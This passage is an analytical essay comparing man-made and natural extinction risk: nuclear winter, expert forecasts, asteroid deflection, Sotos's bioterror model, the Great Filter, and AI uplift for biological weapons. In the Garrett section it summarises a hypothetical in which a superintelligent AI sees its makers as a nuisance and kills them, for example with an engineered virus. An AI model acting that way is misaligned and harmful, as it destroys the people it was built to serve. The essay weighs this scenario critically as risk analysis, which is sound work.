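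Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to compare nuclear risk with natural risk. They take Kennedy's lower estimate of the odds of nuclear war, one in three, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end the species. On these assumptions, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, which is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk and over 250 times the tightest one.

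This comparison uses an exceptionally bad year. If every other year since 1949 had carried no risk, the average annual risk would be about 1 in 230,000, which is below the 1 in 87,000 limit but still above the 1 in 870,000 one. The 0.1% is also an assumption, and whether it is too high or too low depends mainly on nuclear winter.

In a nuclear winter, burning cities and oilfields send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years and causes harvests to fail. Researchers disagree about how severe this would be, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that over 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and over 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. The severity depends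 on how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can test either at full scale.

Even by Xia and colleagues' estimates, about three billion people would survive the larger war. Either war would kill far more than 15% of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but the estimates don't show that humans would die out. In the worst case the researchers modelled, the war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, about 1% of one estimate of the soot from the impact that killed off the dinosaurs. A nuclear war could still leave survivors much less able to cope with a later disaster such as a pandemic.

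The world's arsenals have shrunk from over 70,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, but a new arms race could reverse that. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord said he knew of no established scientific route from a war with current arsenals to human extinction. He expected the arsenals to grow, because the last major treaty limiting them was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again.

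### Estimates of the total risk

In 2020 Ord attributed most of his one-in-six estimate to AI that doesn't share human goals (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000. His total for man-made risks is therefore more than a thousand times his total for natural ones. He intended these figures only to show the right order of magnitude, and Thorstad has argued that those for engineered pandemics and climate change are too high.

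Ord gave no new figures in the 2024 talk because he had rounded the original ones so heavily that none of his estimates had shifted enough to change them. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and because a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear peace work had stopped providing it. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes that raised the risk and large changes that lowered it.

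In *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord thought climate risk had fallen, since emissions were no longer on the worst path that scientists had considered. The UN's climate panel had also become 95% confident that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by less than 5 degrees. This casts doubt on an example from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who cited a rough 1% chance of 20 degrees of warming. Even at 5 degrees per doubling, that would take sixteen times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. Surprises such as a break-up of low clouds could still add several degrees. In a forum discussion of Ord's piece, one reader pointed out that the panel now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than before, and someone conceded in reply that "mixed" might be a better summary of the change in climate risk.

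The most systematic attempt to collect such estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and "superforecasters" tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, in this case over periods of up to two years. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Both groups estimated the chance of extinction and of a catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The next table compares the extinction figures with other estimates.

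| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of risk experts, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 17% |
| Median tournament expert, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Most cautious limit on natural risk | Extinction from natural causes | 78 years, as in the tournament | Below 0.54% |

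In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. They had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

The superforecasters have a good record, but nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to 2100. The experts may have been unrepresentative, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on the format of the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000",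 instead of a percentage. Experts who have thought about probabilities for years may be less affected by the format, but the tournament didn't test this.

A more recent survey covers only AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that between 38% and 51% of 2,778 AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The large overall estimates rest mostly on AI and engineered pathogens, so anyone who rejects the arguments about those two should expect a much smaller total risk.

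### What the lowest forecasts imply

The limit on natural risk helps the comparison only if man-made risk is above it. If natural risk is at most 0.1% a century, for example, a man-made risk of 1% must be larger. But we couldn't tell from the limit alone whether a man-made risk of 0.05% is larger, because natural risk could be anywhere between zero and 0.1%.

The median superforecaster put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Natural causes almost certainly account for less than 0.54% over the same period, so man-made hazards are the greater danger overall. The comparison is less clear for individual causes. The median forecast for extinction by nuclear war was 0.074%, which is below the natural risk of about 0.09% possible under the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. For engineered pathogens the median was 0.01%, about the same as the highest natural risk possible under even the tightest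 limit.

Some estimates are much lower. Ten of the 161 tournament forecasters gave nuclear war zero chance of causing extinction. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Ord's talk, puts the annual chance at about 6 in a trillion, roughly a 200,000th of the tightest limit on natural risk. Someone who accepted his figure and thought every other man-made risk was similarly low could not use that limit to show that man-made risk is larger than natural risk.

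But that person would still need a reason to think that natural risk is close to its upper limit. Grilo puts the annual extinction risk from volcanoes at about 3 in 100 trillion, so by his figures nuclear war is about 175 times more dangerous than volcanoes. A fair comparison needs estimates of both natural and man-made risk, and the hazard table suggests that the natural risk is far below its limit.

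Grilo is also much too confident in his figures. He supports them partly by extrapolating from the worst years of war between 1400 and 2000, none of which included a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Other commenters objected that he hadn't allowed enough for the possibility that his model is wrong. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong, and the true annual risk in that case is one in a million, the overall risk is at least one in a billion, or about 170 times his figure. Grilo replied that a model that predicts a high risk deserves less weight because past wars have killed only a small share of the population. His reply is weaker because past wars weren't fought with the same weapons.

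On the evidence here, man-made extinction risk is probably larger than natural risk, but how much larger depends on technologies with no long record. The case that man-made risk is larger is stronger for disasters that kill a large share of humanity but leave survivors. A single nuclear war might do that, and the world has come close to nuclear war at least once within living memory.

### Deflecting asteroids

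Engineers have begun to learn how to push asteroids off course. On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The change was so large partly because the impact threw rock backwards into space, which gave the asteroid an extra push.

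A small push can make an asteroid miss the Earth if it comes early enough. If an asteroid's speed changes by two centimetres a second, after ten years it will be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, which is roughly the Earth's radius. Its orbit can magnify the change further. Larger asteroids are harder to deflect. An asteroid one kilometre wide has about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos if it is made of similar material, and one ten kilometres wide has about 240,000 times the mass. A spacecraft like DART would hardly affect the ten-kilometre asteroid, so engineers would probably need nuclear explosives or a very long warning.

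Carl Sagan and the radar astronomer Steven Ostro warned in a 1994 *Nature* article, "Dangers of asteroid deflection", that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Far more asteroids will miss the Earth than hit it, so a government bent on destruction would have many more to choose from than a government protecting the planet would need to deflect. Sagan and Ostro suggested that misusing deflection technology could be a greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

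Current figures make their argument easier to assess. A 1 in 120,000 chance over the coming century is about 1 in 12 million a year. A permanent deflection system would add more danger from large asteroids than it could remove if the yearly chance of someone misusing it to cause a comparable impact were higher than that. Nobody can show that the chance of misuse is so low. But aiming an asteroid at the Earth is much harder than making one miss, and it might take years of repeated pushes that other countries could watch and perhaps undo. Such a weapon would also be too slow to be of much use to a government that already has nuclear missiles.

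Sagan and Ostro's concern is a good reason to keep searching for asteroids but not to have a powerful deflection system ready. If astronomers find a large asteroid decades before it is due to hit, there should be time to build what is needed. Comets from the outer solar system are the exception, because they might arrive with only a year or two of warning.

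## How long technological civilisations last: a model and the evidence from the sky

Nobody knows how long technological civilisations usually last, because the only known example, ours, hasn't ended. Some researchers have tried to calculate it from guesses about the people who could destroy civilisation. Others have looked for evidence in the sky, because a galaxy full of old civilisations should look different from one where they all end early.

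### Sotos's model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), the American physician John Sotos models a civilisation in which biotechnology has given many people the means to destroy it. His model has two parameters:

- E is the number of actors, meaning people or groups who could each end civilisation.
- P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year.

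If the actors are independent and E and P never change, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

The probability that civilisation survives falls to one half after about 0.7/(EP) years, which is the median survival time. If a million people (E) have the means to end civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance (P) of using them in any year, the median is about 700 years. That P is so low that someone who lived for a million years would have only a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation.

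To estimate E, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found about 180,000 with five or more relevant papers. This is a rough proxy, since many of them couldn't make a dangerous pathogen, while people in secret laboratories may publish nothing. With a P of one in a billion, 180,000 actors would give a median lifetime of about 3,900 years. Sotos concludes that the median for human civilisation is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society, which requires a higher P or a larger E. With 180,000 actors, a median of one century would require a P of about 1 in 26 million.

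We can't learn much about P from the fact that nobody has ended civilisation yet. If all 180,000 people had had the means for the past twenty years, that would amount to 3.6 million person-years without a catastrophe of that kind. By the standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural extinction (a relative likelihood of 0.1), this would rule out only values of P above about 1 in 1.6 million.

Cooper had made a bolder claim in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that every species that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its rocket-building computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, EP would have to be large for every such species.

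### Testing the assumptions

The actors may not be independent. If would-be destroyers acted only in conspiracies of a thousand, a million people would amount to a thousand independent actors. With P unchanged, the median would rise to about 700,000 years. Imitation could lower the median, because news of one attack might make others more likely to try.

The model also assumes that the first use always ends civilisation. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 0.15% a year. This would rise to perhaps 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them. The increase would cause about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million per extra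 epidemic. Civilisation survived Covid-19, which killed more people than that in 2020. If only one attack in a hundred ended civilisation, Sotos's 700 years would become 70,000, and the failed attacks would give governments a warning.

They might use the warning to develop a lasting defence, which the model leaves out. At an annual risk of 0.1%, a civilisation that needed a century to make engineered pathogens harmless would have a 90% chance of surviving that long.

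Sotos's formula is mathematically correct, but its least realistic assumption is that E and P stay constant. They probably won't do so for long enough for the formula to be useful. Biotechnology is getting cheaper, so E will probably grow. If E started at a million and doubled every ten years, with P fixed at one in a billion, the median lifetime would drop from 700 years to 56. But if EP kept falling fast enough, civilisation could last indefinitely, as with any other annual risk.

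### Uncertainty about P

Even if all the assumptions hold, putting a single best guess for P into the formula gives too gloomy an answer. Suppose, using made-up numbers that are not from Sotos's paper, that E is a million and everyone has the same unknown P, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a billion. The average is still one in a billion.

If P were exactly the average, civilisation would have a 0.09% chance of lasting 7,000 years. If P is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a billion, the overall chance is about 25%, because the chance is about 50% at the lower value and practically zero at the higher one. The expected lifetime also rises from 1,000 years to about 5,300. Almost all of the improvement comes from the possibility that people are much less dangerous than the average suggests.

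Known differences between actors don't help in this way. If we know that half a million people have a P of 0.1 in a billion and the other half million have a P of 1.9 in a billion, the dangerous half are definitely there, so the chance of lasting 7,000 years goes back to 0.09%. It is slightly lower than if everyone had the average P. For example, if two actors each have a 10% chance of attacking, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, it is 80%.

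Differences between actors also make the average hard to estimate. If one scientist in ten thousand accounts for nearly all the danger, a psychologist could interview hundreds without meeting anyone who seemed dangerous.

### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?", meaning extraterrestrials. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so even a modest chance of a civilisation at each one would imply many civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, about a thousandth of its age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. This conflict between expectation and observation is the Fermi paradox.

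Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R is the number of stars that form each year.
- fp is the fraction of stars with planets.
- ne is the number of habitable planets for each of those stars.
- fl, fi and fc are the fractions of those planets that go on to develop life, then intelligence, then a detectable civilisation.
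- L is how long a civilisation stays detectable, in years.

Self-destruction could explain the silence by making L small. The economist Robin Hanson put the problem more generally in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across space, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals with big brains. We are at the eighth step. Nothing among the billion trillion stars in view seems to have completed the ninth, so something must make at least one step extremely improbable, and Hanson calls this the Great Filter.

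Hanson's argument requires only a few ambitious groups to expand, even if everyone else stays at home. He expects those groups to leave visible marks by collecting starlight or taking planets apart. The silence is harder to explain when other galaxies are considered too. Universe Today describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping, who argues that if probes can cross the Milky Way in 300,000 to 20 million years, they could also reach other galaxies.

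If the improbable step is behind us, we have already been lucky, but if it is ahead, our future looks bleak. Hanson therefore thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more likely it is that something stops it afterwards.

A temporary collapse isn't enough to stop a technological civilisation. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that Europe took about a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome, a short time for a civilisation that could last millions of years. Sotos's attackers would therefore have to end civilisation permanently, or end it again each time it recovers.

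### Biotechnology as the filter

Sotos claims that his model can account for the filter. Half of the remaining civilisations die during each median survival time, so after 80 such periods only one in 2^80, or about one in 10^24, is left. If all civilisations develop advanced biotechnology before they spread vigorously between the stars, this could explain why none are visible.

But the share of civilisations that survive long enough to expand depends on how long they have to wait before they can. Hanson thought that small, self-reproducing spacecraft might be possible within a few centuries. If the median lifetime is 100 years and expansion becomes possible after 300, one civilisation in eight survives to expand. The wait would have to be 8,000 years for the odds to fall to one in 10^24. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paradox would hardly change even if 99% of civilisations annihilated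 themselves, because the other 1% could still fill the Galaxy.

Differences between species cause another problem. Suppose one species in a thousand is so peaceful, or so naturally resistant to disease, that its EP is close to zero. Then about one species in a thousand survives, however dangerous biotechnology is for the rest. A danger can therefore make human extinction likely and still leave far too many civilisations to explain why we see none.

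### Garrett's case for AI

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett says he thinks AI could be the filter. He assumes that every technical civilisation develops AI early on and that rival groups then use it as a weapon. Fast automated decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. A civilisation that survives this may build an artificial superintelligence, which might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

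A species spread over several planets might survive a disaster on one of them and learn from it. But Garrett expects superintelligence within decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. He therefore suggests that a typical civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years. He takes the astronomical terms of the Drake equation to be about 0.1 when multiplied together, and the next three terms to be another 0.1, which he calls optimistic. That gives

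N = 0.01 × L

or one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at any time. He says this is consistent with the failure of searches so far.

Garrett's scenario is consistent with a small N, but so are very different assumptions. If the three biological terms multiply to one in a hundred million, and civilisations last a billion years, N is also one. Garrett chose a short L because of his scenario, so the resulting small N isn't evidence for it.

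Garrett's filter also has to stop almost every civilisation, because even with a low average lifetime, a few could survive and expand. On his figures, a new civilisation appears about once a century, or 50 million over five billion years. If only one in a million escaped the filter and expanded, there would still have been about 50 expansions.

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, simulated the history of the Galaxy and found that the probability of self-annihilation affected the number of intelligent species more than anything else they varied. They chose the values for that probability themselves, so the simulation does not estimate how likely self-annihilation is.

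### Whether a surviving AI would be visible

An AI that kills its makers may outlive them, which is a serious problem for Garrett's filter. He accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the Galaxy. His filter therefore explains an empty sky only if the AI also dies or stays where nobody can see it. The essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". If such AIs usually spread, an empty sky is evidence that few have ever existed nearby, perhaps because few civilisations get far enough to build one. AI could therefore still be the main danger to humans.

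One commenter on the essay replied that an AI might expand too fast for anyone to see it coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, it could cross the Galaxy only about 100 years behind the light from its starting point. Almost every young civilisation would then see an empty sky until shortly before the AI arrived. Another commenter answered that if this were common, most planets would have lost their chance to produce a civilisation long ago, and nearly all young civilisations would have appeared much earlier in the universe's history than humans did. The arithmetic seems right to me, though the conclusion depends on how early intelligent life can appear.

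*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that AI could suppress expansion into space by making decisions more rational, if the main motives for expansion are prestige and romance. The paper rejects this as a general rule because what is rational depends on one's goals. It argues that a civilisation with AI and self-running industry would probably send at least quiet probes, which might be hard to find.

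*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that contraception leads intelligent species to die out through falling birth rates. It also proposes that the machines they leave behind never become conscious, and so stop working once their makers are gone. But a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to copy itself and spread. Bacteria do both, and few people think they are conscious.

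There might also be many living civilisations that our telescopes can't detect. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) models a civilisation whose technology changes at an exponential rate α, so that it stays within the range we can detect for

τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

years, where Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology we could notice. If technology doubles every five years, this is about 100 years, and for very fast machine civilisations it is under 20. This could explain the lack of radio signals without anyone dying. It is less helpful on why nobody has visibly rebuilt the stars, unless advanced civilisations also have no use for them, or use them in ways we can't recognise.

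### Whether the filter is behind us

Hanson uses an example to show how improbable steps would look to those who got past them. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. Almost everyone fails. But in the rare cases where someone opens all five, the last three take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third.

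The same could be true of evolution. A step that took several hundred million years on Earth might normally take far longer than the universe has existed, and nobody could tell from the fossils. If there were several such steps, they should be roughly evenly spaced, and Hanson does find about five roughly equal periods between major changes in the fossil record. The evidence is loose, because some of the changes coincided with environmental events such as the rise of oxygen.

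Sandberg and colleagues argue that an empty sky should not have surprised us. Their explanation resembles the example with an unknown P. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for each factor, the chance is one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes very small at once.

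They then do this with the Drake equation. The most uncertain term by far is fl, which they let range over about 200 powers of ten because nobody knows how life began. Before considering evidence from the sky, they find a 52% chance that there is no other civilisation in our galaxy and a 38% chance that there is none in the observable universe. Once they account for nobody having found one, these chances rise to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The higher figures come from treating the lack of settlement as evidence, while the lack of radio signals from nearby stars makes little difference.

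The range of 200 powers of ten is a judgement, not a measurement, and someone who thinks life starts easily will reject it. But the result doesn't depend entirely on that range. Random combinations of only other researchers' published guesses still gave a 30% chance of an empty galaxy.

### What the silence is evidence for

When Sandberg and colleagues take the empty sky into account, their median estimate of the fraction of habitable planets where life arises (fl) falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. Their median for how long a civilisation remains detectable (L) falls by at most a factor of about two. They conclude that the empty sky is "very weak evidence" about whether humans will soon go extinct.

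A simpler example shows why. Suppose an astronomer starts out with three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before looking | After finding an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are very rare | 60% | 86% |
| They are common but nearly always destroy themselves | 10% | 14% |
| They are common and often spread | 30% | 0% |

The empty sky rules out the last possibility and fits the other two equally well, so their odds relative to each other stay at six to one. She should worry slightly more about self-destruction than before, but only because there are fewer alternatives left. (In practice she shouldn't go all the way to zero, since she might have failed to recognise what she was looking at.)

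Some philosophers think that a person's own existence is evidence that there are many beings in her position. If they are right, species at our stage are probably common, which makes a filter ahead of us more likely. Other philosophers reject this principle, and with it this reason to expect a filter ahead.

Astronomers could learn more by finding dead civilisations, but most ways of dying would be hard to see. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, calculate that an observer would have to be within about eight times the Earth-Sun distance, closer than Saturn, for the flash from all the world's nuclear weapons to look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst. The glow that fallout causes in the air would fade within several years. After an engineered plague, gases from the bodies might enter the atmosphere for about a year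 if the disease killed only people, or about thirty years if it also killed animals. Astronomers would have to look at the right planet at the right time, so not having seen a civilisation die is hardly evidence that none has.

Finding simple life that began independently on Mars would be more informative, because it would suggest that life starts easily. That would remove much of the uncertainty that lets Sandberg and colleagues place the improbable step in the past. They say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. The filter could still be a later step in our past, such as the evolution of complex cells or intelligence, but there would be fewer past steps it could be.

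## Whether engineered organisms could bring civilisation down

Sotos's model takes it for granted that a biologist with the right skills could end civilisation. Before an engineered organism could do that, several things would have to happen, and each needs its own evidence:

- Capability: someone can make or obtain a sufficiently dangerous organism.
- Intent or accident: someone decides to release it, or lets it escape.
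- Production: there is enough of it, in a form that can infect people.
- Spread: it reaches a large share of the world.
- Failure of response: quarantine, drugs and vaccines don't stop it in time.
- Collapse or extinction: the losses break the world economy or kill everyone.

We multiply the chances of the links to get the chance of the whole chain, estimating each one as if the earlier links had already happened. Six links at 30% each give about 0.07%. A sceptic can easily make the answer too small by splitting one link into three without raising the chance of each. Success at one link also tends to make success at others more likely. A team that can design a new pathogen can probably grow it, and an accident can skip mass production, since one infected laboratory worker may be enough to start an epidemic.

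The evidence is good for the early steps towards collapse and weaker for the later ones. Laboratories have let pathogens escape, governments have produced biological weapons in bulk, and natural diseases have spread around the world despite efforts to stop them. But nobody has shown that an engineered organism caused a pandemic (the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed), and no disease has ever ended a worldwide civilisation.

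### Escapes

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, twenty years after H1N1 had vanished from the human population. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates as it passes from person to person, so this virus can't have been circulating all that time, and had almost certainly been in a freezer. Virologists suspect either a laboratory accident or a failed trial of a live vaccine, but nobody has found records that show which. A widely repeated estimate is that 700,000 people died.

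This is the best evidence that a human mistake can start a pandemic. It is much weaker evidence about collapse, because the virus was an ordinary influenza and most people over about 25 already had some immunity to it.

The following year, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham caught the disease and died. Health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, and only her mother caught it from her. Smallpox is far deadlier than influenza, but the response worked because smallpox spreads more slowly and there was already a good vaccine.

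### Governments and cults

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. The government blamed contaminated meat until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. South Africa also had a secret programme in the 1980s, according to a Think Global Health article by two of the scientists behind the warning about mirror bacteria.

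The Soviet record shows that a state can develop and produce biological weapons, and hide both activities from other states for years. It is weaker evidence that a state would intend to cause a worldwide disaster. Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, and a government that released a contagious disease would have to expect it to spread to its own population.

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its several thousand members, which puts it in what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

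Some people conclude from Aum's failure that a working biological weapon may be much harder to produce than it looks, since the group was rich and determined. Others think Aum may have made particular mistakes that a more competent group would avoid. One failure isn't enough to show which view is right, and it is better evidence about the 1990s than about the 2030s, when the tools will be cheaper and the instructions better.

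### The mousepox and bird flu disputes

When the Australian team published its mousepox result in 2001, critics complained that the paper showed how to make a virus that overcomes a vaccine. Supporters of publication said that earlier papers had already made the result predictable, and that people working on defences needed to know about it. Mousepox doesn't infect humans, and no responsible scientist would test whether the same change would make a human virus deadlier. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could make a pathogen that threatens civilisation.

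By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it almost never passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each deliberately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. An American advisory board asked the journals to hold back the details, but changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both were published that year. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work for a year, and the US government paused funding for it from 2014 to 2017.

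The scientists said the results would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Opponents thought the benefit was small compared with the risk of an escape. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that the risk at his own laboratory was less than once in tens of billions of years.

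Fouchier knew his own safety equipment far better than his critics did, but his figure is hard to believe. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contained a serious error, and the true risk in that case were 0.01% a year, the overall risk would be thousands of times higher than he estimated. The results themselves were somewhat reassuring. Making a virus spread well is a separate problem from making it deadly, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air didn't die.

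### What AI adds

In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model trained on genomes to write complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the team had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the model's training data. Doctors might one day use such designs against antibiotic-resistant infections.

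This is evidence about capability, because nobody had previously used an AI to design a working genome. But the researchers were experts, they started from one of the best-understood viruses, and about 19 in 20 of their designs failed. Someone who wanted to cause harm would also have to get the DNA made, and many suppliers screen their orders.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

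Those percentages represent four people and five people, so even if AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would probably not have shown it clearly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have made no difference. The result counts against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist within weeks. It is weak evidence about newer models or people who already have laboratory experience, and no similar trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet.

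AI developers worry about skilled people as well. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stricter safeguards to their strongest models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices with biological weapons. "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" (Anthropic, June 2026) judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. It is compatible with the trial, since a team that already has equipment and training can use advice that a beginner could not.

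### Why a terrible pandemic might not be enough

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, partly because of how many people might be able to attempt one. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) opens by quoting an interview in which Ord says that cheaper biotechnology makes the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" thousands or millions of times larger. Thorstad thinks the evidence falls well short of supporting Ord's figure. A bigger pool makes an attempt more likely, but extinction also requires a pathogen that can kill practically everyone, and having more potential attackers doesn't show that such a pathogen is possible.

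Even a disease that infected 95% of humanity and killed 95% of those it infected would leave about 800 million survivors. That would be far worse than any pandemic in history. If both figures were 99%, more than 160 million people would survive. To leave fewer than ten thousand, the disease would have to spare only about one person in a million.

Isolation makes this harder still. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, lost about a fifth of its people. A pathogen would have to reach remote islands, Antarctic stations and submarines before anyone there learned of the outbreak and cut off contact. Some people would also have genes that protected them. A disease that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favours milder strains.

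The last point is the weakest because it describes only a tendency. HIV kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, but only after years in which they can pass it on. A designer could aim for the same delay, and natural selection might not act fast enough to change the pathogen. Evidence from other species fits the sceptical case better. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and it may not have been the main cause even in those.

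Specialists disagree about this as much as anyone. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares biorisk experts with superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The median expert gave extinction from an engineered pathogen a 1% chance, a hundred times the median superforecaster's figure. Yet the experts expected fewer biological attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050 than the superforecasters did. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about how likely such an attack is to lead to extinction, for which there is no historical record.

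In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *David Thorstad*, Thorstad praises effective altruists for warning about pandemics before Covid-19 and complains that the world has become complacent again. But he argues that if pandemic prevention is worth funding because it might save a million or ten million lives, it has to compete with malaria prevention. It automatically takes priority only if it protects the whole future of the species.

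### Collapse needs less

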